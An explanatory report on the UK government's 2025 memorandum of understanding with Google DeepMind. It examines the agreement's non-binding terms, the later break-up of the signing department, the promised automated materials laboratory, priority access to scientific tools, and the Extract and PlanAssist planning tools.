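# The UK government's partnership with Google DeepMind on science and AI security

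## The agreement: who signed it and what it commits them to

On 11 December 2025 the British government published a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the AI company Google DeepMind. An MoU is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. This one runs for three years and covers AI in public services and schools, AI tools for scientific research, and research into the security of AI systems. It is not a contract. It commits neither side to spend money, and neither can sue the other for failing to keep it.

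Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind is still based in the city, as Kahn noted in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (2025). It develops Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for the government's side of the agreement. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the department in February 2023 from parts of two older ones, one for business and one for culture and digital policy, according to its last accounting officer statement (DSIT, 2026). When Labour came to power in 2024, it expanded DSIT by moving in the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's shared online services, and the Incubator for AI,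 which builds AI tools for public bodies, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

DSIT also housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in 2025, along with what it called a more focused remit. It tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and researches the risks they pose to national security and public safety. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, so British testing of frontier AI already depended on their goodwill before anyone drafted this MoU.

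The MoU came at the end of a year in which the government made several such deals. In July 2025 it reached an agreement with Google Cloud on replacing outdated government IT and another with OpenAI. Google announced £5 billion for AI infrastructure and research in Britain shortly before President Trump's state visit in September. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the press release for the DeepMind partnership, presents the MoU as the latest in this series of Google commitments.

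Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed for the government, and Hassabis signed as DeepMind's chief executive. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) uses "Google DeepMind" as a label for the actual party, Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The distinction has little legal weight because the MoU is not binding. It matters for the procurement clauses, though, because Google also wants to sell cloud services to government, and the MoU mentions its cloud business by name.

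The body of the document covers three areas. On public services, the parties will look for uses of AI across government, and DeepMind will try to adapt Gemini to England's national curriculum. On science, DeepMind will give British researchers priority access to its scientific tools, and the two sides will support automated laboratories and work on datasets. On security, DeepMind will share information and research with AISI, give it access to frontier models, and explore with the government how AI could strengthen the country's cyber defences.

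### The general terms

The MoU took effect on the date of the last signature and lasts 36 months. The published text has no signature dates, but if both parties signed around the time of publication, the MoU expires in about December 2028. It is voluntary and expressly not legally binding, and it does not affect any existing or future binding agreement between the parties. It creates no financial commitments and does not require either side to pursue any particular commercial deal.

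The MoU covers procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. DSIT "intends" to follow the law in future purchases, which it is already required to do. Taking part in the MoU gives Google DeepMind and its affiliates no advantage or disadvantage in any competition for public work. The parties also have "no intent" to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in a future purchase. Such a conflict could arise, for example, if a supplier helped a department work out what it needed and then bid to provide it.

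The sentence about conflicts of interest records what the parties intended to do in December 2025, but it doesn't forbid anything. The MoU doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for conflicts, and it has no procedure for dealing with them.

The MoU's paragraph on data is firmer, and is the only one that contains the word "shall". Both sides must follow data protection law with anything they share, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Most of the paragraph's force comes from data protection law, which would bind both parties even without the MoU.

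The agreement sets no targets, milestones or review date. It names no officials and does not require the parties to report on progress. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the partnership is working only from what the parties choose to publish.

The agreement mainly sets priorities and makes it easier for the two sides to work together. Civil servants can spend time on a project because a secretary of state has signed up to it, and DeepMind's staff know whom to call. It also creates political expectations, since a minister who has promised scientists priority access will face questions if they don't get it. But it gives nobody a legal remedy. If DeepMind withdrew a tool or the government lost interest, the other side could only complain.

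DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a company post about the new research agreement. Voluntary arrangements like this can achieve a lot while both sides want them to, but they are at risk if either side changes its mind.

Because no court will ever interpret the MoU, its verbs are the best guide to how much each party was willing to promise. They vary a lot:

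- Britain's researchers "will receive" priority access to DeepMind's scientific tools. This is about as firm as the document gets, and anyone can check it later by asking researchers what they received. The soft part is the noun. The MoU has no definition of "priority access", and according to the UK government's press release, DSIT and DeepMind still had to determine it after signing.
- Google DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. A few meetings would be enough to keep that promise, whether or not any department ever used the product.
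- Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering expertise for possible projects with departments and the Incubator for AI. This is a permission, and there is no way to break it.

The verbs show how firmly the parties committed themselves, but they are a poor guide to what work is happening. When the parties signed, the Incubator for AI was already trialling Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues described the trial in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (2025), DeepMind's main post on the partnership. The MoU therefore uses its weakest verb for a kind of work that was already under way, and "will receive" for a benefit whose terms nobody had yet settled.

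### Two agreements and several announcements

The parties released several texts on 10 and 11 December 2025, but these concern only two agreements: DeepMind's MoU with DSIT and a separate research MoU between DeepMind and AISI. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents the research MoU as an important part of the wider DSIT partnership.

The text of the research MoU does not appear to be public. Outsiders know about it from the two sides' summaries and from an interview in which William Isaac, a principal scientist at DeepMind, told Kahn that it involves no financial or commercial exchange. In their summary, Isaac and Larter list three areas of joint research. AISI's announcement lists only two of them, omitting the social and emotional effects of AI. AISI described its list as "initial", so the omission may not be significant, but without the text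 outsiders cannot tell whether the third area is a shared commitment or mainly DeepMind's interest.

The press release and DeepMind's posts are publicity, but they contain promises that are absent from the DSIT MoU. The largest is that DeepMind would open its own automated laboratory in the UK in 2026. This pledge appears in the press release and in the post by Hassabis and colleagues, who added that robots there would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. In the MoU, the parties agree only to work together to support the launch of automated laboratories in the UK, without naming an owner or a date. In the same post, DeepMind proposed specific tools for cyber defence, Big Sleep and CodeMender, while the MoU has only a general line about exploring AI for that purpose.

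In other places, the MoU goes further than the announcements. It includes "priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI, a phrase that appears in neither the press release nor DeepMind's posts. It also offers scientists DeepMind's "latest" tools, while the press release offers "existing" ones, which is narrower if taken literally.

Neither the MoU nor the publicity is enforceable, so these discrepancies matter less than they would in a binding deal, where the contract would normally prevail. A chief executive's dated public promise is arguably harder to abandon than an undated clause in an MoU, so it is fair to judge the partnership by the laboratory even though it isn't in the agreement.

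### The link to the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal

In the MoU's introduction, Google DeepMind commits to supporting the goals and implementation of the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal. The two countries' leaders signed this pact on AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Special Relationship Reboot* (2025). The wording of the DeepMind MoU's aim to "enhance cooperation in science and technology matters" comes from the deal's preamble, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government.

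Washington suspended the US-UK tech deal in the same week that the DeepMind MoU came out, if the Financial Times reporting relayed in investingLive's *US suspends UK tech deal amid wider trade tensions* (2025) is right about the date. Kendall left for San Francisco on 11 December, partly to see how the deal was "already delivering". Five days later, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume.

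The US could suspend the Tech Prosperity Deal because it is itself an MoU and its text made it dependent on progress with a broader trade agreement of May 2025, as ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* explains. The disputes that delayed it had little to do with science. American officials objected to British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). They also disliked the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Google, the contracting party to the DeepMind MoU, pays this tax.

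Talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, but Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described it as still reportedly "on ice" in July. British ministers became more willing to discuss the digital services tax in August, after Washington threatened 100% tariffs, as Ventura reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). By late October the deal had been only partly revived, with the tax and online safety still unsettled, and companies had abandoned some of the investments they had pledged alongside it, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Cooperation has meanwhile continued in particular fields. The two countries were due to sign new fusion agreements in September, including a supercomputing partnership between national laboratories,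 according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

None of this suspends the DeepMind MoU. No clause makes it conditional on the Tech Prosperity Deal, and British scientists can use a DeepMind tool whatever happens to the tax on Google's revenues. But the Tech Prosperity Deal is also an MoU, and its troubles show how fragile such agreements are. Two heads of government launched it with great ceremony, and one side stopped it within three months over a dispute about something else.

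### The break-up of the department that signed

The bigger change for the DeepMind MoU was a new British prime minister. Keir Starmer resigned in June 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. Burnham immediately sacked Kendall and abolished DSIT. According to Kirkwood, he had suggested before taking office that he would drop Starmer's "tech boosterism". The MoU therefore lost its signatory, its department and some of its political backing within a few days.

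The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, sets out where DSIT's work went. AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Science went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Incubator for AI moved with it because the incubator had become part of the service, as Dunlop pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Government cyber security policy also went to the culture department, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*.

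Set against the MoU, the new map looks like this:

| Subject in the MoU | Where the matching government work now sits |
|---|---|
| AI across the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Projects with the Incubator for AI | Culture department |
| Scientific research and automated laboratories | Business department |
| Joint research with AISI and its access to models | Cabinet Office |
| National cyber resilience | Culture department |

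Only the science strand is still handled by a single department. AI policy is not cleanly divided between departments. The business department keeps responsibility for AI growth, innovation and infrastructure, the government told MPs in a letter summarised in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

Reorganisations like this slow work down for a while. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reports that a consultant who works closely with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October. A contract would survive the reorganisation because someone would still have to carry it out, but an MoU with no milestones or named officials depends on people remembering it and wanting to continue it.

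The fact sheet does not mention the MoU, and no public statement appears to say which minister is now responsible for it. The agreement survived the break-up because Kendall signed it "on behalf of the Crown". The formal record unexpectedly points to Lisa Nandy, who stayed on as culture secretary. When she made her formal affirmation for the enlarged post on 21 July, the Privy Council (2026) recorded her new title with "Science, Innovation and Technology" in brackets after it. The entry for Jonathan Reynolds, the new business secretary, has only "Business and Trade" in brackets.

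The brackets most likely contain the offices that still exist in law. New ministerial titles usually come into use before a legal order recognises them. In 2023 that order, *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), which also covered other departments, came into force almost three months after DSIT began work. If the brackets do show the legal offices, the office that signed the MoU passed to Nandy, whose department did not receive AISI, science policy or AI strategy.

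In practice the best candidate is probably Kanishka Narayan. He was a junior minister in DSIT when Kendall signed, and he is now Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. That role puts him close to the science strand and AISI, but it doesn't extend to the culture department, where the Incubator for AI now sits. In September the government told MPs that it had not yet settled where a small number of DSIT's policy areas and corporate functions would go, and that it expected to do so by the end of that month.

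## Science: the automated laboratory and priority access to DeepMind's models

The science strand stayed intact when DSIT was broken up. It includes the partnership's most concrete promise, an automated laboratory that DeepMind said it would open in the UK in 2026. Hassabis and colleagues said the laboratory would work on materials science, and named batteries, solar cells and computer chips among the products that better materials could improve. The UK government put superconductors first in its press release.

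A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, which is very low for every superconductor in practical use. Most hospital MRI scanners keep their magnet coils in liquid helium at about −269 °C. Some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at much milder temperatures, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. A material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure could make scanners cheaper and let power cables carry electricity with almost no loss. Physicists have searched for one for decades, and several claimed discoveries have been discredited.

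### How the laboratory should work

The fullest public description comes from two undated job advertisements, Google DeepMind's *Laboratory Manager, Material Discovery* and Google DeepMind's *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films, DeepMind*. The company calls the place the Materials Discovery Laboratory and plans to run it as a closed loop, in which the results of each round of experiments shape the next. In outline, such a loop has four steps:

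1. A model proposes a material: which elements, in what proportions and in what crystal structure. It may also suggest a recipe.
2. Robots make a sample. For a bulk solid they typically mix powders and bake them in a furnace. For a thin film, they deposit vaporised material onto a wafer, often in a vacuum.
3. Instruments characterise the sample, which means finding out what it is and how it behaves. X-ray diffraction, for example, reveals the crystal structure, and so whether the robots made what the model proposed. For a superconductor, researchers also need to measure resistance and magnetic behaviour as the sample cools.
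4. Software compares the results with the prediction and picks the next batch. Failures are useful here, provided the laboratory records them, because they show which recipes to avoid.

Gemini would act as a kind of "scientific brain" for all this, as Kahn put it, with a team of human researchers in charge.

The difficulty of reaching DeepMind's figure of "hundreds of materials per day" depends heavily on what counts as a material. The thin-film scientist's job includes designing workflows that screen thousands of compositions on one wafer. Laboratories can do this by gradually varying the mix of elements across the surface, so that each spot has a slightly different composition. If each spot counts as a material, hundreds a day is modest, but making hundreds of separate bulk compounds a day and confirming the structure of each would be far harder. The announcements don't specify which DeepMind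 meant.

Either way, the loop would speed up testing, which has fallen far behind prediction. Zhao (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, described ElementsClaw, an AI agent built by two Chinese universities, Alibaba's research arm and other partners. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and predicted 68,000 possible superconductors. The team had made four and confirmed that they were superconductors. A laboratory that tested 300 samples a day could test them all in under eight months if every synthesis worked first time, but some would fail.

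But the best of those four materials superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin, about −267 °C, and faster testing would not have raised that temperature. A model that learns from known superconductors, most of which need extreme cold, may mainly suggest others that need it too. Automation also does little to help after a discovery, when other laboratories have to reproduce the result and engineers have to turn the material into something useful. In the 1980s, physicists found ceramics that superconduct in liquid nitrogen, a much cheaper coolant than helium, but brittleness and manufacturing costs still limit their use.

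It is also unclear how much of the scientific reasoning Gemini can do. In August 2026 the Japanese technology site TechFeed summarised an article in The Decoder about a DeepMind trial of AI co-scientist, the company's Gemini-based research assistant. The trial linked the system to a semi-automated high-temperature furnace, and the system devised an alternative recipe for a two-dimensional material that chemists had previously made only by a hazardous etching process. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the work produced a layered structure close to the target, but the researchers had not yet confirmed its atomic structure. People led this experiment, but the system handled the trial's computer science task on its own.

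*Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, offers a likely reason: general models have absorbed what scientists write in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that researchers learn through years of failed experiments. An automated laboratory could record some of that craft as data, which is a good argument for building one, though the models' lack of it is also a reason to expect a slow start.

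### Has it opened?

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is no public confirmation that the laboratory has opened, and DeepMind does not appear to have published an address, a staff count or a first result. In its job advertisements, DeepMind was still "establishing" the laboratory. It wanted a manager to look after furnaces and vacuum systems and oversee compliance with COSHH, the British rules on hazardous substances, preferably someone with experience of setting up a new site. DeepMind was therefore hiring for real equipment, but the advertisements are undated, so it is unclear how far it had got. A company can run a laboratory for months before publicising it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that DeepMind has missed its date.

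Ministers have distanced the government from the laboratory. On 29 December 2025, less than three weeks after the press release had promoted it, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question about it for DSIT in the House of Lords. She called it an independent DeepMind initiative, paid for entirely by DeepMind, and said the government would not run it, according to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary business. She repeated in February that the government had no part in operating it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

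That arrangement protects taxpayers if the laboratory fails, but it leaves no minister responsible for making sure it opens. Neither the MoU nor the publicity around it offers outside scientists time on the machines or a right to the results. British researchers who don't work there would benefit mainly from whatever DeepMind chose to publish or share.

The MoU's clause covers more than this one site and also commits the parties to deal with "practical challenges" in setting up automated laboratories. Such laboratories do not depend on DeepMind. Attwood (2026) reported in November, in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, that the University of Nottingham has developed one for materials discovery. The state has also joined a $450 million funding round for CuspAI, a British company that uses AI to search for new materials, according to Dina (2026),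 in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*.

### Priority access to four tools

The promise to scientists outside DeepMind is priority access to its software. The MoU names four tools, and they do very different jobs.

AI co-scientist is a team of Gemini-based agents that proposes research hypotheses. According to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, some agents generate ideas, one reviews them like a journal referee, and another runs a tournament between the ideas that remain. Other agents then refine and combine the best ones. A scientist sets the goal and receives a summary at the end.

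AlphaEvolve designs algorithms by using Gemini to generate changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in many scheduling problems, but poorly when checking it requires a slow experiment.

AlphaGenome predicts what a change in DNA will do. Given a stretch of up to a million DNA letters, it estimates how strongly cells will use the genes there, which helps researchers judge whether a mutation might cause disease. A laboratory has to sequence the DNA first, although both the government's press release and Kahn described AlphaGenome as doing the sequencing itself.

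WeatherNext is a family of weather forecasting models that learn from decades of weather records, whereas conventional systems solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Once trained, the models produce forecasts much faster and with far less computing power.

Priority access may be worth less than the announcements might suggest, because many other researchers can already use some of the same models. DeepMind had opened AlphaGenome to non-commercial researchers around the world in June 2025, six months before the MoU, and Google already supplied WeatherNext forecasts through its cloud services. AI co-scientist was harder to get at the time, but in May 2026 Google DeepMind made it available to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation (Google DeepMind, 2026). In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias introduced three experimental tools that draw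 on systems including Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve. A public tool that draws on AlphaEvolve may offer less than the full system, so priority access would probably still help most with AlphaEvolve.

Google DeepMind has also promised "accelerated access" to scientists at all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, as part of the Genesis Mission, the American government's programme for AI in science. The offer covers DeepMind's most advanced science models and agents, including all four tools on the British list. British scientists may therefore have priority over those in Germany, for example, but not obviously over those at the American laboratories. The American offer is also better defined, because it applies to the staff of particular institutions and began with AI co-scientist on the day of the announcement. The British offer is to "the UK's scientific research community",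 which could mean anyone from a professor to a company chemist.

DSIT and DeepMind don't appear to have published the details they left open at signing. There is no public eligibility rule, application route or count of the British scientists who have received access. In the latest official account, on 25 February 2026, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that work on the MoU was under way but "still in its early phases for many commitments" (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026). DeepMind may have privately given particular laboratories access since then, but outsiders cannot tell how many or on what terms.

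Almost 190,000 researchers in the UK have used AlphaFold, according to Hassabis and colleagues, and they needed no priority scheme because DeepMind put the predictions online for everyone. Most scientists benefit more from the free release of a tool than from priority access to it. Priority could still be valuable for systems that are expensive to run, if it meant larger computing allowances, early versions or help from DeepMind's engineers. DSIT could have asked for any of these explicitly, but the MoU mentions none of them.

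### Fusion data and the AI for Science Strategy

Under the MoU's third scientific item, DeepMind "will continue to collaborate" with the government and British scientists to identify priorities for AI-ready datasets in important fields, such as fusion energy. A dataset is AI-ready when it has been cleaned, labelled and documented well enough for a model to learn from it. Fusion experiments produce huge quantities of sensor readings from gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to merge, and different machines often record them in different formats. Britain has plenty of raw data because the JET fusion experiment in Oxfordshire ran for forty years before it closed in 2023.

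A model trained on such records might predict when the hot gas is about to become unstable, or help engineers control it. But the parties agree only to identify priorities, and a list of useful datasets would be enough to meet that commitment. In February, Baroness Lloyd gave datasets as her only example of work still in its early phases. She had been asked who would oversee access to the data and how they would document the process, but her answer covered neither point.

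Those terms matter because good scientific data is valuable to a company that trains models. The MoU's firm paragraph on data mostly protects personal information, which fusion measurements don't contain. It has no rule on whether DeepMind may train commercial models on a public dataset it helped prepare, or whether rival companies would get the same files. Publishing the data openly would settle much of this, because everyone could then use it on equal terms.

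Ministers present all of this as support for the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, which covers data, computing power, skills and autonomous laboratories. Lord Vallance introduced the strategy with Narayan, who is now the minister most likely to oversee the MoU. In April 2026 Vallance told the Lords that the government had put "up to £137m" behind the strategy, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). The MoU adds no money to that. DeepMind's offer fits the strategy's general themes better than its first mission, which is to speed up the development of new drugs. AlphaGenome and AI co-scientist could help with that mission, but the materials laboratory probably won't, at least directly.

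### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its best-known scientific tool. Over the previous year DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects, and nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Those who left included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold.

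Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the company had given each project a single grand challenge, but that "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. Earlier, the programme had looked for problems whose solution opens the way to many others, with protein structure as the model case. Kohli (2026) called these "root node" bottlenecks in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*.

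DeepMind confirmed the moves, but a spokesperson said that many of them had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. If so, much of the change came before the MoU. The public database and prediction server remain online, and outside researchers were not worried. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated, expected little effect on AlphaFold's usefulness because other groups had already built on it.

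The change has both benefits and drawbacks for the partnership. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve already run on Gemini, so they should gain from the new strategy, and DeepMind moved some of the AlphaFold researchers to fusion and genomics, both of which matter to the MoU. General agents are also starting to do work that once required a dedicated research project. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, October 2026) showed how researchers could use Google's agent software to find and rank possible antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like molecules that kill microbes, within hours.

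DeepMind is more likely to stop developing the specialised models, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. The MoU entitles British scientists to use DeepMind's latest tools, but it doesn't require DeepMind to keep developing any of them. Scientists also lose some control when they move from a released model to a hosted agent. In 2024 DeepMind gave academics access to AlphaFold 3's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so they could keep using and adapting the model after the team had gone. They can't do that with an agent that runs only on Google's computers. *Conjecture machines* acknowledges a related problem, that custom software scientists built around earlier models often worked badly with later ones.

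The MoU has also lost its other signatory. In August, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. Hassabis will still advise DeepMind from London, so he could continue to press for the laboratory and for access for British scientists. But his decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free reportedly caused friction inside Google, where it brought in little direct revenue. Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, will make the next decision of that kind.

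## Public services and schools, and the dispute over dependence on Google

The MoU's promises on public services are its most tentative, but public services are where ordinary people are most likely to encounter DeepMind's technology. Councils across England can already use Extract, a planning tool built on Gemini, and Google has won a government contract for a second. Extract is the best documented of the partnership's projects, so readers can check DeepMind's claims about it against a detailed evaluation.

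### Extract and the 40-second claim

English councils keep records of places where special planning rules apply. A conservation area protects the character of a neighbourhood, an Article 4 direction removes the right to make certain changes without applying for permission, and a tree preservation order protects particular trees. Many of these records exist only as scans of old paper documents. Before planning software can use one, an officer has to type in the details and redraw the boundary on a digital map.

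The Incubator for AI built Extract with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) to do most of that work. MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025) describes the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads the text, including handwriting, and fills in set fields such as dates and tree species. The software forces the answers into the right format, though it can't force them to be correct.
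2. Extract finds the map in the document and works out where it belongs. It looks for features that appear on both the old map and a modern one, such as road junctions, then stretches and rotates the old map until they line up.
3. Image models trace the boundary or mark the trees. One of them is Meta's Segment Anything Model, so Extract doesn't depend on Gemini alone.
4. Extract converts the shapes into real-world coordinates, and an officer checks and corrects the draft before exporting it.

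In December 2025 Hassabis and colleagues wrote that converting one document by hand took up to two hours and that Extract would do it in 40 seconds, up to 180 times faster. Google had already quoted the 40-second figure from the British government in June 2025, in *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*. That same month, MHCLG Digital put the time at under three minutes and the cost at about 10p, and The Construction Index reported three minutes a record in trials at three councils.

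The incubator later tested Extract on 413 documents for which councils already had digital records, and published the results as *Extract evaluation*. Extract took two minutes on average to produce a draft, and occasionally as long as ten. The incubator concluded that the tool was "not suitable to be an automated solution" because officers still had to check and correct its work, which took 5 to 20 minutes when the draft was good.

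"Up to two hours" is also the maximum for manual work. The incubator assumed that most records take around 40 minutes by hand and some only 15. The 180-fold claim therefore compares the slowest manual job with only the machine's part of the new process, leaving out the officer's checking. The incubator estimated that Extract would cut the work on a typical council's 600 or so documents from 515 hours to 260, making the whole job about twice as fast.

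The incubator had low confidence in this estimate because it had timed only a few users, in test conditions. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since the incubator assumed that a poor draft saves no time. But the incubator was evaluating its own product, and it used documents that councils had already managed to digitise. The remaining documents may be harder.

Accuracy varied a lot with the type of document:

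| Type of record | Estimated number in England | Already on the national data platform | Drafts with a good map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | about 12,000 | 86–88% | 81–89% |
| Article 4 directions | 9,000–16,000 | 18–30% | 40–58% |
| Tree preservation orders | 175,000–215,000 | 16–20% | 58–72% |

Extract does best on conservation areas, where councils have the least left to do. A "good" map can still contain mistakes, because for the two kinds of area it needs only 80% overlap with the boundary that a person drew. The same document can produce different drafts, so the incubator ran its test set three times. Extract did well every time on 64% of documents and badly every time on 22%.

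Officers had entered the date correctly in 66% of existing records for tree preservation orders, while Extract got it right in 93%. Extract has more difficulty with maps. Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), an account by the contractor that led the early trials, reports that many of the eight testers redrew the boundaries themselves. The team responded by adding editing tools.

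MHCLG opened Extract to every council in England for free in June 2026. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that 50 planning authorities were using it by then and had processed over 1,000 documents. The backlog was well over 100,000. The government had hoped to help councils digitise all their planning documents by the end of 2026, according to The Construction Index, but at launch Extract handled only three types of document.

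Extract is a useful tool, and the government delivered it on time. But it is weak evidence for the MoU because the incubator started work on it in November 2024, more than a year before Kendall and Hassabis signed.

### PlanAssist, the tool that Google sold

The second tool, PlanAssist, helps officers assess householder applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions. It sorts applications, finds the policies that apply and drafts a provisional assessment. Officers still have to weigh competing considerations themselves, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026).

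Unlike the MoU, PlanAssist involves money. DSIT ran the competition for the contract on MHCLG's behalf, under the name Augmented Planning Decisions. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, publicised the opportunity on 4 November 2025, before DSIT published the MoU on 11 December. DSIT published the formal tender notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025), five days after the MoU. On 5 February 2026 it awarded the contract to Google Cloud, with DeepMind and the AI company Faculty as associates. The contract is worth £6.9 million before VAT, according to the award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026).

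DSIT had just become DeepMind's partner when it judged a bid that involved DeepMind. The MoU's procurement clause was meant to cover this situation, and nothing in the public record suggests that DSIT broke the clause. Google beat four other bidders, including PA Consulting and Cognizant, and each had to build a working prototype in two weeks.

But even in a fair competition, a bidder keeps any advantage it gained from earlier work. Extract already used Gemini, and Google DeepMind (2026) presented the new tool as following from Extract's success. The two-week build was also unpaid, which a large company can more easily afford, and none of the five bidders was a small or medium-sized firm.

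The UK government promised in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that PlanAssist would cut processing from eight weeks to four in an average case. DSIT had defined the target more narrowly when it advertised the work, excluding anything software can't speed up, such as site visits and the 21-day statutory consultation. Homeowners still have to wait through those steps, so PlanAssist could meet DSIT's target without delivering decisions in four weeks.

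PlanAssist's first results have been described in two ways. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, reported that it had reduced assessment times "by up to 58%". According to Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), Google has also described the 58% as a reduction in the average time officers spend on assessment tasks, which is a very different claim from a maximum reduction. In either case, the figure covers only the time officers spend on assessment, not how long applicants wait for a decision.

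Fifteen councils are now in the trial programme, which will use live applications for 12 months. The government wants to offer PlanAssist to every English council by the end of 2027, and councils will be free to refuse it. A qualified officer must review each assessment, but Urbanist Architecture pointed out that omissions are harder to catch than misquoted policies, because a report that never mentions a constraint may look complete. Such an omission could occur if Extract put a boundary in the wrong place and a hurried officer approved it.

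### Gemini for Government and the curriculum version

The MoU's other two promises in this area are much less developed. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" a Gemini for Government offer, which the UK government said had the "potential" to automate routine tasks for civil servants. Google already had a product of that name, which it agreed in August 2025 to supply to American federal agencies for 47 cents per agency. That price plainly wasn't meant to cover Google's costs. The MoU doesn't give a price, a date or a list of departments for a British version.

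DeepMind "will seek to develop" a Gemini model for schools that is "grounded" in England's national curriculum and safe enough for the government to accept it in classrooms. Hassabis and colleagues described this more loosely as "exploring how to tailor" Gemini to complement the curriculum. "Grounded" could mean that the model looks up curriculum documents before it answers, or that DeepMind trains it on them. Either would be easier than getting the model to produce accurate explanations and exercises at the right level, which it would still have to do because the curriculum mostly sets out what pupils should learn. The Department for Education, which is responsible for England's schools, did not sign the MoU.

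In her February update to the Lords, Baroness Lloyd did not say whether these two promises were among those still in their early phases, and neither has a deadline. For now, it is more useful to ask whether the evidence DeepMind offered for AI in schools supports the plan.

### The evidence from schools

One of the two studies Hassabis and colleagues cited was a pilot in Northern Ireland, where they said Gemini had saved teachers "an average of 10 hours per week" on administration and lesson planning. A photo caption in the same post put the saving at "up to 10 hours", which is consistent with that average only if every teacher saved exactly 10 hours.

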